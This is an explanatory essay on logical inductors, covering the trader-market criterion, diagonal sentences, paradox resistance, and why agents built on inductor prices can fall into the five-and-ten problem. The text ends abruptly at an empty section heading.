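# Why logical inductors cannot fully predict their own actions, and why agents built on them must explore at random

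## What is a logical inductor, and how could it guide a choice?

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. These statements include open conjectures and claims about what a given program prints. Since the inductor is itself a program, they also include claims about its own probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the concept and proved that computable logical inductors exist. The paper is about belief and doesn't explain how to act, but an agent could choose an action using an inductor's probabilities for the statement "this agent takes action a today" and for statements about what follows if it does.

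Much of the theory in this area is about problems with that plan. The agent's actions and its probabilities for those actions depend on each other. The agent also gets no evidence about actions it never takes. The usual remedy is to occasionally take each action at random, but this can mislead an agent whose reward depends on someone's prediction of its behavior.

### Uncertainty about a known computation

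A person can be unsure of a computer program's output for two reasons. If the program reports the result of a hidden coin toss, the person needs information about the coin. If it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the answer already follows from the definition of π, and the person just hasn't calculated it. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical.

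Ordinary probability theory works for the coin but not for the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense of "implies", so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The theory therefore allows φ only a probability of 0 or 1, even though one in ten is the sensible answer for someone who has not worked out the digit. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950.

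Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the standard defence of the laws of probability. They argued that anyone who violates the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money for certain. A bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the bettor does not know can put together such a set. The laws are so strict because being safe from every possible bookmaker requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of what one knows.

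The assumption is unrealistic, and Oesterheld (2023) observes in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that it also creates contradictions when an agent has to choose in an environment that can contain a description of the agent. This is common in games, where the other players try to predict what the agent will do.

### Shares, prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book argument but require their reasoner to withstand only those betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could carry out.

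Logical induction is set up as a market. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On day n, the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence and will buy or sell at that price. These prices can be read as probabilities, since someone willing either to buy or to sell the share at 70 cents is treating φ as 70 per cent likely.

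A logical inductor learns which sentences have been proven from a deductive process, a procedure that releases growing finite sets of proven sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on. In the paper's main example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Such a process is reliable but slow. A proof of a claim about the output of a very long computation may take a very long time to appear, and the interesting part is how the claim's price behaves in the meantime.

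The other side of the market consists of traders. A trader is an algorithm that produces a set of orders for each day n, specifying how many shares of particular sentences to buy or sell. The quantities are formulas in the market prices up to and including that day's, so a trader can respond to those prices. A trader must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to write down its formulas for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The formulas must also be continuous, so that a slight change in a price changes the size of an order only slightly. Without this condition, sentences about the market's own prices could leave the market with no stable price.

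One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and the double negation costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of the double negation. It makes one cent, and the two holdings cancel whether φ turns out true or false. The orders shrink to zero as the gap between the prices closes. The trader can correct the market this way without any information about whether φ is true or what it means.

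### Exploitation and the criterion

Every reasoner with limited time will sometimes misprice things, so a single profitable trade is acceptable. It is a problem if a trader can keep profiting without limit from a limited stake.

A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects the logical connectives, so "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. A world is plausible on day n if every sentence in D_n is true in it. In a given world, a trader's holdings after n days are worth the cash it has received, minus the cash it has paid, plus one dollar for each share it has bought of a sentence true in that world, minus one dollar for each such share it has sold. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

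Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After day 9 it has spent $4.50, and it could still lose all of it, because the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. The proof on day 10 rules out those worlds. The trader's ten shares, bought for $5, are now worth $10, and its net worth rises by 50 cents a day from then on. The trader exploits the market because its plausible losses never exceed $4.50 while its plausible gains grow without limit.

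If the same trader instead buys a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, every day at the same price of 50 cents, its gains grow without limit in worlds where the sentence is true, and so do its losses in worlds where it is false. No proof ever rules out either kind of world, so the trader is gambling and does not exploit the market.

A trader can exploit the market even if no sentence it buys is ever proven. Suppose φ and ψ are both undecidable, but the axioms prove that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, paying 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process has output "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, gaining at least 5 dollars each time.

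A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This condition is called the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm builds one by finding, each day, prices at which a mixture of traders can earn almost nothing.

### What the prices learn, and when

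The criterion is stated only in terms of trading losses, but it has many consequences for reasoning. The most useful one for agents concerns patterns in what can be proved.

Take a program, prg, that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and suppose that its running time grows enormously from one input to the next and that no single proof covers all inputs at once. Let φ_n be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φ_n has a proof, since one can run the program and look, but the deductive process will reach that proof only on some day far later than n. Writing φ_n down is quick all the same. The sequence of sentences is therefore efficiently computable even though checking them is not, and for any such sequence of theorems Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

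P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

For large n, the price of the nth sentence is close to one dollar by day n, however far off its proof may be. Prices likewise go to 0 for efficiently computable sequences of disprovable sentences. "Logical Induction" calls this provability induction and compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough of them had checked out.

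The argument is a trader. Suppose that P_n(φ_n) fell below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait for the proof, and only then look for the next bargain. It would never have more than 90 cents at stake, and each round would bring in at least 10 cents. Since there would be infinitely many rounds, the trader would exploit the market, which in a logical inductor cannot happen. Any other threshold below a dollar gives the same result. (The real proof smooths out the jump at 90 cents, since traders must be continuous.)

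Similar traders enforce relations between the prices of different sentences. The axioms prove that exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, so the sum of their day-n prices approaches 1 as n grows, even if no efficient method can tell which one is true. Likewise, if the agent provably takes exactly one of actions a and b on each day n, the day-n prices of "the agent takes action a on day n" and "the agent takes action b on day n" will also approach a sum of 1.

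These guarantees hold only in the limit. Provability induction means that for every margin ε there is some day N after which P_n(φ_n) stays within ε of 1, but the theorem puts no bound on N. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor still satisfies the criterion if every price on day 23 is set to zero. The same is true if prices are changed on any finite number of days, because the reasoner can lose only a finite sum on those days.

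A better algorithm would not come with a usable timetable either. Suppose a computable function gave, for each sentence φ and margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ must exceed 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price has missed a deadline for some ε. If φ is provable, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price in a logical inductor converges to a value below 1, so it eventually misses a deadline. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computation, so no such function exists. A theorem that an agent built on an inductor does well in the long run is therefore compatible with any finite record of bad choices.

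### An agent that consults the prices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the shorter presentation of the work by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, lists as one drawback of their algorithm that it does not make decisions. An agent also needs a rule that turns prices into actions.

Let A be a program that reads the prices P_n on day n and then outputs 5 or 10, to represent taking a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. "A outputs 5 on day n" is a sentence about a computation, like the claims about prg. We can write it down from A's code and the number n without running A, so both it and "A outputs 5 on day n and receives 5 dollars" have prices on day n.

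A wants to know how likely a payoff is given that it takes a certain action. The market doesn't list conditional bets, but they can be built from ordinary shares. A conditional contract on φ given ψ is a bet on φ that is cancelled, at no cost to either side, if ψ turns out false. Suppose a share of ψ costs 40 cents and a share of "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents. Buying one share of "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, and selling three quarters of a share of ψ brings in 30 cents, so the package is free. Its later payoff, in dollars, is as follows.

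| Case | One share of "φ and ψ" | 0.75 shares of ψ, sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ true, φ true | +1.00 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| ψ true, φ false | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| ψ false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is exactly a bet on φ at 75 cents a share that lapses when ψ is false. The 75 cents is the ratio of the two market prices, 0.30 to 0.40, and the same ratio defines conditional probability:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ).

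If somebody offered the conditional bet at 60 cents, a trader could buy it and sell the package, for a sure gain of 15 cents if ψ turned out to be true. If ψ turned out to be false, both bets would lapse and the trader would gain nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 because an inductor's early prices can be incoherent. If the market on day 17 priced "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped ratio would give a probability of 1,200%. They also prove that an inductor conditioned throughout on one sentence ψ is again a logical inductor, for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. This result does not quite cover A's case, because A conditions on a new sentence every day, and on any day it will not take at least one of the actions it is considering.

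The basic agent computes, for each action a, the expected payoff conditional on taking it,

V_n(a) = the sum, over possible payoffs u, of u × P_n(A receives u | A outputs a),

and outputs the action with the highest value. Suppose that on some day the market has not fully worked out how the bills are handed over and leaves a little room for A ending up with nothing:

| Sentence | Price on day n |
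|---|---|
| A outputs 5 | 0.40 |
| A outputs 5 and receives 5 dollars | 0.38 |
| A outputs 10 | 0.60 |
| A outputs 10 and receives 10 dollars | 0.54 |

Then V_n(5) is 5 × 0.38/0.40, or 4.75 dollars, and V_n(10) is 10 × 0.54/0.60, or 9 dollars, so A takes the ten. For payoffs that can take many values, Garrabrant and colleagues rescale the payoff X to lie between 0 and 1. They define its expectation on day n as the average of n prices, those of "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n". For example, if n = 2 and X equals 0, ½ or 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the two prices are 0.7 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5, the ordinary expected value of X.

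*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which predates logical inductors, considers an agent that would rate each of its possible policies (rules that fix in advance what it does given what it learns) by the expected payoff conditional on the logical fact that its own program outputs that policy. The paper notes that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed at the time to supply the probabilities. Logical inductors supply them, but the formula divides by the probability the inductor assigns to the action. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that knows its own behaviour therefore divides by zero for the actions it knows it will not take.

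### Newcomb's problem and two ways of valuing an action

Philosophers disagree about whether conditional expected payoff is the right measure of an action. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque one containing either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The contents of the boxes are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

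Evidential decision theory values an action by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action, so it uses probabilities conditional on the action. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) works this out for a predictor that never errs. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is certainly there, and the value is 1,000,000. Given that it takes both, the opaque box is certainly empty, and the value is 1,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, and it would do so even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses, one box is worth 1,000,000 × p and both are worth 1,000,000 × (1 − p) + 1,000, so one box is worth more whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

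Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. Nothing the agent does now can change whether the opaque box contains money, so the theory uses the same probability q of a full box for both actions. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 × q dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 dollars whatever q is. Causal theorists grant that agents who take one box tend to leave richer, but reply that the predictor had already favoured those agents before they chose, and that each could have had another 1,000 dollars by taking both. Evidential theorists find it odd to defend a theory whose followers so reliably get the small prize.

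The basic agent is evidential, because V_n(a) uses conditional prices. If the predictor is a program, the market also prices the sentence "the opaque box is full on day n", and a causal agent could use its unconditional price for both actions. Suppose the price of "A takes one box" is 0.60, and the conditional price of a full box is 0.90 given one box and 0.10 given two. The unconditional price of a full box is then 0.58. The evidential agent's expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, while the causal agent's are $580,000 and $581,000.

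## What happens when an action depends on the prediction of it?

An agent that reads a logical inductor's prices can base its action on the price that predicts that action. This creates a problem that is older than logical inductors and easiest to see when the prediction is a definite answer rather than a probability.

Let F be a program that reads the source code of any other program and outputs "left" or "right" as a forecast of what that program will print. Let D be a program that runs F on D's own source code, waits for F's output, and prints the other word. (A standard trick lets a program contain its own source code.) If F outputs a forecast, the forecast is wrong. If F runs forever without outputting one, D prints nothing, and F has made no forecast. So F fails on D, however F is written. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no algorithm can decide, for every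 program, whether the program eventually stops.

A second program could still easily predict D by running F on D and reversing the answer. D can make a predictor wrong only if D can run that predictor. A predictor that is allowed to give probabilities can also answer "50 per cent", which F cannot.

### A sentence about its own price

For a logical inductor, the counterpart of D is a sentence about the inductor's own price. Fix a rational number p strictly between 0 and 1. For each day n, let χ_n be a sentence for which the axioms prove

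χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < p.

In other words, χ_n is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists for every n, so χ_n is called a diagonal sentence. It is quick to write down, but checking it takes as long as computing the inductor's prices for day n, which may be a very long time.

No price for χ_n can be close to the truth on day n. If the price is below p, the sentence is true and the price is too low by more than 1 − p. If the price is p or higher, the sentence is false and the price is too high by at least p. With p = 0.5, the price is off by at least 50 cents every day. An error of this size doesn't by itself make a forecast bad, since a 50 per cent forecast for a fair coin is also off by half on every toss.

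Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to price the diagonal sentence just as it would a coin with bias p. Their paradox resistance theorem states that

P_n(χ_n) → p as n grows.

*Logical Induction* gives the example of a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign less than 80 per cent to this claim at ten tomorrow morning". If you become confident of the claim, you make it false, and if you become doubtful, you make it true. The only belief that doesn't undermine itself is one so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as above or below.

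### The two traders behind the theorem

If the theorem failed, one of two traders could exploit the market.

Suppose first that for some margin ε the price of χ_n exceeds p + ε on infinitely many days. On each of those days χ_n is false, because its price is not below p, and a trader can tell this from the price alone. The trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process disproves the sentence, and then looks for the next such day. Until the disproof arrives, χ_n is true in some plausible worlds, where the trader owes a dollar, so it can lose less than 1 − p − ε. Once the disproof arrives, it keeps the whole price. The trader repeats this infinitely many times and gains more than p + ε each time, so it exploits the market.

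Suppose instead that the price falls below p − ε on infinitely many days. On each of those days χ_n is true. A second trader buys one share for less than p − ε and collects a dollar when χ_n is proved. It gains more than 1 − p + ε a round and never has more than p − ε at stake.

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, a trader who sells above 85 cents is selling a worthless share, and a trader who buys below 75 cents gets a share worth a dollar. Neither can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor, so the price leaves the band between 75 and 85 cents on only finitely many days. The same holds for every narrower band around p, so the price tends to p.

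Both traders, as described, switch abruptly from no order to a full share when the price crosses a line, which the rules forbid. The seller can use a ramp instead. At a price of x it sells nothing if x is at most p + ε/2, a full share if x is at least p + ε, and in between it sells

(x − p − ε/2) / (ε/2)

shares. The ramp begins above p, so the seller still never sells a true sentence.

The ramp creates a second problem, because small sales on many days could add up to a large stake before the first disproof arrives. To prevent this, the seller multiplies each order by 1 minus its number of open shares, which are the shares it has sold of sentences that are still undecided. It then never has more than one open share, and its net loss can never exceed 1 − p. Its total sales are still unlimited. If they were finite, the number of open shares would eventually stay below one half, because the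 deductive process settles the old ones. The seller would then sell at least half a share on every later day with a price above p + ε, and there are infinitely many such days, so the total could not be finite. Garrabrant and colleagues track open shares in the same way to prove their theorem about sentences whose truth values look random.

### Why a trader may not jump

The theorem about a logical inductor's prices would apply to nothing if the diagonal sentence left the inductor no prices to post. The ban on abrupt traders ensures that such prices exist. For example, a market might have a single sentence χ, "my price today is below 50 cents", and two possible traders. The jumping trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. The sloped trader buys (0.50 − x)/0.10 shares at a price of x dollars, selling if that number is negative, and never trades more than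 one share.

| Price of χ | χ is | Jumping trader | Its profit | Sloped trader | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | true | buys 1 | 0.70 | buys 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | true | buys 1 | 0.55 | buys 0.5 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | false | sells 1 | 0.50 | does nothing | 0 |
| 0.52 | false | sells 1 | 0.52 | sells 0.2 | 0.104 |
| 0.70 | false | sells 1 | 0.70 | sells 1 | 0.70 |

The jumping trader earns at least 50 cents at every possible price. If the rules allowed it, no market could be a logical inductor. The sloped trader earns money at almost every price, but it stops trading at exactly 50 cents, and the market can post that price.

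The sloped trader's order goes from positive to negative without a break, so it has to pass through zero. With many sentences at once the argument needs a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The prices of k sentences form a point in a k-dimensional cube, and Brouwer proved that any continuous map of such a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the following map, in which T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at the current prices:

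new price of φ = old price of φ + T(φ), cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the map leaves a set of prices unchanged. If the trader buys φ at those prices, φ must already cost a dollar, or the map would raise its price. If the trader sells φ, the price must already be zero, or the map would lower it. So the trader buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, and it can't gain in any world.

For the sloped trader, the map sends 50 cents to itself. For the jumping trader, it sends every price below 50 cents to a dollar and every other price to zero, so it changes every price.

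The theorem proves that a suitable point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and applying the map repeatedly may not reach it. With the sloped trader, a starting price of 49 cents goes to 59 cents, then to 0, and then alternates between a dollar and 0 forever. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues instead searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. By continuity, some such list lies close to the fixed point. The gains over all days then add up to at most one dollar.

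That deals with a single trader, but an inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable one. The algorithm lists these traders, makes a copy of each for every budget of b dollars, and adds the copies' orders together, giving trader number k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). Trader number k joins on day k, so each day's sum is finite. The combined orders form one continuous trader, the mixture. The copies in it can lose at most two dollars in total, so if any one of them could gain without limit, the mixture would too. The prices keep the mixture's gains below a dollar, so none of them can.

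Suppose a second trader joins the one-sentence market and buys a fifth of a share of the diagonal sentence χ every day at any price, perhaps because χ has lately been true more often than not. The two orders cancel at 52 cents, where the sloped trader sells a fifth of a share. χ is false at that price, so the steady buyer loses 10.4 cents a day to the sloped trader. With a budget of one dollar, the buyer runs out of money in about ten days, and the price returns to 50 cents. If the sloped trader were steeper and reached a full share within one cent of p instead of ten, the price would rise only to 50.2 cents. Steeper traders hold the price closer to p, and a trader who keeps betting on one side loses money.

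### Programs that do the opposite of what they predict

A program can create the same situation without Gödel's lemma. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, the first author of "Logical Induction", described a program A that reads the price P_n("A outputs left on day n"), goes left if that price is below one half, and goes right otherwise. A biased version replaces one half with another number p. In both versions, the sentence "A outputs left on day n" is true exactly when its own price is below the threshold, so it is a diagonal sentence, and its price tends to the threshold.

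If p = 0.1, an inductor that has learned how the program works gives a probability, or price, of about 0.1 to A going left, and A goes left on the days when the price is slightly under 0.1. Over ten days the price might be 0.1002 nine times and 0.0998 once. A would then go left once, and the average price would be 0.10016. A is deterministic, but to the inductor its output is as uncertain as the toss of a biased coin, so designers of agents use such programs as a source of exploration.

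A logical inductor can be this uncertain about its own output even though it has very good access to its own beliefs. The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues describes this access for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n and any efficiently computable margins δ_n that shrink to zero. If the price of φ_n is inside the interval from a to b by more than δ_n, the inductor's price for "the price of φ_n on day n is between a and b" approaches 1. If the price of φ_n is outside the interval by more than δ_n, that second price approaches 0. The theorem doesn't cover prices within δ_n of an endpoint, and the diagonal sentence's price ends up there. The inductor can tell with increasing precision that its price for "A goes left" is about 0.1, but A's choice depends on a digit finer than that precision.

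Considering the question earlier doesn't help the inductor predict the action. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) shows that an inductor's current price for a sentence approaches its current expectation of that sentence's price on a given later day. Its expectation for the day-2n price of "A goes left on day 2n" tends to p, so its price on day n tends to p too. Once enough time has passed for an efficient trader to recompute the prices of day n, the price of "A went left on day n" goes to 0 or 1.

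Distant digits of π are also hard for an inductor to predict, but this is because efficient traders have no time to compute them. The inductor therefore gives about 10 per cent to "this remote digit is a 7". An inductor built to withstand faster traders would predict more of the digits. It would still price its own diagonal sentences at p, because those sentences refer to its own prices and the two traders in the proof can still trade against it.

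### How often the program goes left

The price of "A goes left" tends to p, but the share of days on which A goes left need not. Two theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues concern this share, and their conclusions differ because they assume different things about how soon outcomes become known.

Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_i, each of which the axioms can prove or refute, and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. Choose weights w_i between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. The weights pick out which days to look at, and they may depend on the day number and, continuously, on the market's prices so far. The bias of the prices up to day n is

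B_n = [ w_1 (P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n (P_n(φ_n) − t_n) ] / (w_1 + … + w_n),

the average amount by which the prices were too high on the chosen days. The recurring unbiasedness theorem states that 0 is a limit point of B_n, which means that B_n comes within any given margin of 0 infinitely many times. If B_n converges at all, it converges to 0.

The proof again uses a trader. Suppose that from some day on the prices were too low on average by at least a fixed margin. A trader could buy a small amount of every chosen sentence until it had bought about one share in all. Since the shortfall is permanent, the purchases would be sure to make a profit wherever the trader stopped, and it could then begin again. The average error therefore can't stay below zero by a fixed margin, and a mirror-image argument shows that it can't stay above zero by one. It also can't keep jumping across zero without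 coming near it, because each new day moves the average less as the days add up.

Suppose every weight is 1 for program A. The average price tends to p, so p is a limit point of the share of days on which A goes left. A therefore goes left infinitely often and right infinitely often, so its price can't settle on one side of p. The same is true on the even days alone, or on any other set of days that is easy to compute.

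The theorem doesn't guarantee that the share of true sentences converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50 per cent. But each new cluster makes up about nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a cluster the share of true sentences is either about 90 per cent or more, or about 10 per cent or less. The share keeps swinging between these extremes and never settles near one half.

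Program A can behave in the same way. It may go left every day for a very long stretch, while the price stays just under p, and then go right for a longer one. Garrabrant says that A's choices remain unpredictable, although they need not be independent from day to day.

The delay in learning outcomes stops traders from breaking up such runs. Suppose that p is one half and that A goes left on a million days in a row before the deductive process settles the first of them. A trader that bought one share of "left" each day would have up to 500,000 dollars at risk. That amount would grow in proportion to the length of the run, so there would be no limit to its possible losses. A trader that can lose at most one dollar can buy only two shares over the whole run, or two millionths of a share a day. It wins a dollar if the run is all lefts and loses a dollar if it is all rights, so the million days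 amount to a single even bet. If no efficient method can predict which way a run will go, the trader has no advantage.

A trader cannot always learn yesterday's outcome by comparing yesterday's price with p, because traders can use prices only through continuous formulas. If yesterday's price was within a billionth of p and the formula has a ramp a millionth wide, the formula returns almost the same number whichever side of p the price was on. If an inductor's prices stayed far enough from p for traders to tell the sides apart, traders could learn each outcome the next day, and this explanation of long runs would fail.

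The second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, covers days that are spaced widely enough. Let f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on be an easily computed, increasing sequence of days such that a computer can decide whether the sentence for day f(k) is true in a number of steps proportional to f(k+1). If the weights are nonzero only on days in this sequence, B_n converges to 0.

Suppose computing the inductor's prices for day n takes 2^n steps. Then the days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, each 2 to the power of the one before, meet the condition. If we count only these days, the share of lefts converges to p.

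The trader behind this theorem bets a small, fixed fraction of its current wealth on each of these days and sells the shares on the next one, by which time their price has moved close to the truth. Because it bets only a fraction, it never loses more than the dollar it began with, and its gains multiply. If the prices were too low by a fixed margin at infinitely many points in the sequence, its wealth would have no upper limit. The trader can't use this strategy on A's ordinary days, because it would have to place the next bets before it knew the results of the previous ones.

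### Sentences that make themselves true

Program A does the opposite of what is predicted. A program could instead do what is predicted, and the corresponding sentence is σ_n, "my price on day n is above one half", which is true exactly when the price is high. We can work out which prices can last using the same kind of argument that proves paradox resistance.

Suppose that the price of σ_n were between 0.5 + ε and 1 − ε on infinitely many days. σ_n would be true on each of these days, so a trader could buy a share at the posted price, wait for the proof and gain at least ε each time. If the price were between ε and 0.5 − ε on infinitely many days, σ_n would be false on those days, and a trader could gain at least ε each time by selling shares. The price of σ_n must therefore approach the set {0, ½, 1}.

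The one-sentence market gives the same three prices. The sloped trader now buys above 50 cents and sells below, so at a price of x dollars it buys (x − 0.50)/0.10 shares, up to one share either way. At 50 cents it doesn't trade. At a dollar it buys, but the price can't go higher, and it gains nothing on a share that costs a dollar and pays a dollar. At zero it sells, but the price can't go lower, and it gains nothing on a share that sells for zero and pays zero.

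σ's middle price, 50 cents, is much less stable than the other two. If prices move in small steps in the direction of the orders, a price for σ slightly above 50 cents brings in buyers, who push it up to a dollar, and a price slightly below 50 cents falls to zero. For the diagonal sentence, a price slightly above 50 cents brings in sellers, who push it back down.

The criterion doesn't strictly rule out a price that tends to one half. By recurring unbiasedness, the fraction of sentences σ_n that had been true so far would then have to be close to one half infinitely often. The price would therefore have to land just above one half on some days and just below on others, with no pattern a trader could use. The algorithm would also have to keep picking the middle solution, although a solution at either end would usually be available.

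Whether the price of σ_n is 0 or 1 on a given day depends on the traders' orders, not on evidence, since there is no evidence about σ_n apart from its price. If the mixture contains a trader that buys two shares of σ_n at any price, the total order is positive at every price, and $1 is the only solution. That trader pays $1 for a sentence that its own order has made true, so it loses nothing once the proof arrives. A trader that sells two shares at any price can likewise force the price to 0 without losing anything. If the orders allow both prices, the result depends on which one the algorithm's search finds first. An inductor could price σ_n near 1 on even days and near 0 on odd days and be right every time.

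Now suppose a program goes left on day n if the price of "this program goes left on day n" is above one half, and goes right otherwise. Some theories of choice treat every action this way, as a belief that makes itself true. The inductor can predict this program almost perfectly. But if left pays 5 dollars, right pays 10, and the price of "left" is near 1 every day, the program takes the 5 dollars every day. No trader can profit by correcting the forecast, because it is correct.

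## Why can an agent go on misjudging an action it never takes?

An agent can end up with the smaller bill every day without any rule that makes its forecasts come true. It can happen to the basic agent too, which takes the action with the highest estimated payoff. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed how, using the five-and-ten problem, a choice between receiving 5 dollars and receiving 10. Nobody doubts the right answer, so any agent that misses it has a fault in its reasoning. His agent on day n is

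A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and A_n = 10 otherwise.

Here E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and the payoff is U_n = A_n/10, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. If the expectations for the two bills are equal, A takes the ten. Garrabrant described a logical inductor with which A takes the five on every day after some point. This rules out the theorem one would like, that A eventually always takes the ten whichever logical inductor it uses.

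### One rich trader

His inductor works much like the standard algorithm, except that a single trader starts with most of the money. This trader spends it on conditional contracts, which lapse if their condition is false. Some of the contracts keep the expected payoff of taking the five at its true value, and the others keep the expected payoff of taking the ten close to zero.

Suppose that other traders, with one dollar to spend between them, bet that A receives 10 dollars if it takes the ten. At 2 cents a contract, they can buy 50. The rich trader sells them all 50, so the price stays at 2 cents. It does this by selling 50 shares of "A outputs 10 and receives 10 dollars" and buying one share of "A outputs 10". The table shows these trades over four days, in dollars.

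| Day | Price of "A outputs 10" | Price of "A outputs 10 and receives 10 dollars" | A's estimate for the ten | A takes | Trader gets for 50 shares | Trader pays for 1 share | Trader's profit | Its profit if A had taken the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −49 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −49 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −49 |
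| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −49 |

A expects about 5 dollars from taking the five and 20 cents from taking the ten, so it takes the five. Both kinds of share in the table are then worthless, and the trader breaks even on them. The trader's bets about the five are settled, but they are accurate, so it loses nothing on them either. The next day it has the same money and can make the same trades.

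A prefers the five whenever the conditional price of the ten's payoff is below 50 cents, so the trader doesn't need to push it as low as 2 cents. At 50 cents, a seller risks as much per contract as a buyer, so a trader with somewhat more money than all its opponents together can keep A on the five. The opponents can't outgrow it by winning elsewhere. The algorithm's prices keep the combined gains of all traders below a dollar, so the opponents gain less than a dollar between them as long as the rich trader loses nothing.

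Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process settles each day's action and payoff by the following day, which frees the trader's money for the next round. If the process is slower, the trader can use the same strategy on days far enough apart that each outcome is known before the next bet.

This result holds for some logical inductors, but others would lead A to take the ten. The logical induction criterion allows both kinds because it doesn't restrict how the algorithm divides the starting money.

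### Why nothing corrects the estimate

A trader can buy the underpriced contracts on the ten at 2 cents, but it earns 98 cents on each only if A takes the ten. If A does that on only five days, the trader profits only on those days, so its total profit is bounded. A bounded profit is not exploitation, so the criterion permits the wrong price on all the other days. As the inductor gets better at predicting that A won't take the ten, its expected loss from mispricing the ten shrinks.

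A can keep underestimating an action because it never takes it, but when it overestimates an action, A takes that action and learns the true payoff. Suppose the rich trader tried to keep A on the five by betting that a five-dollar bill pays 20 dollars. A would take the five and receive 5 dollars, and the trader would lose its stake the same day.

The loss can also be much larger than 5 dollars out of 10. If A could choose among bills of 1, 5 and 10 dollars, the same trader could price the payoffs of the 5 and the 10 near zero and the payoff of the 1 correctly, and A would take 1 dollar a day forever. The trader can keep A taking any action whose true payoff is higher than the trader's false estimates for the other actions.

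### Why a positive price is not enough

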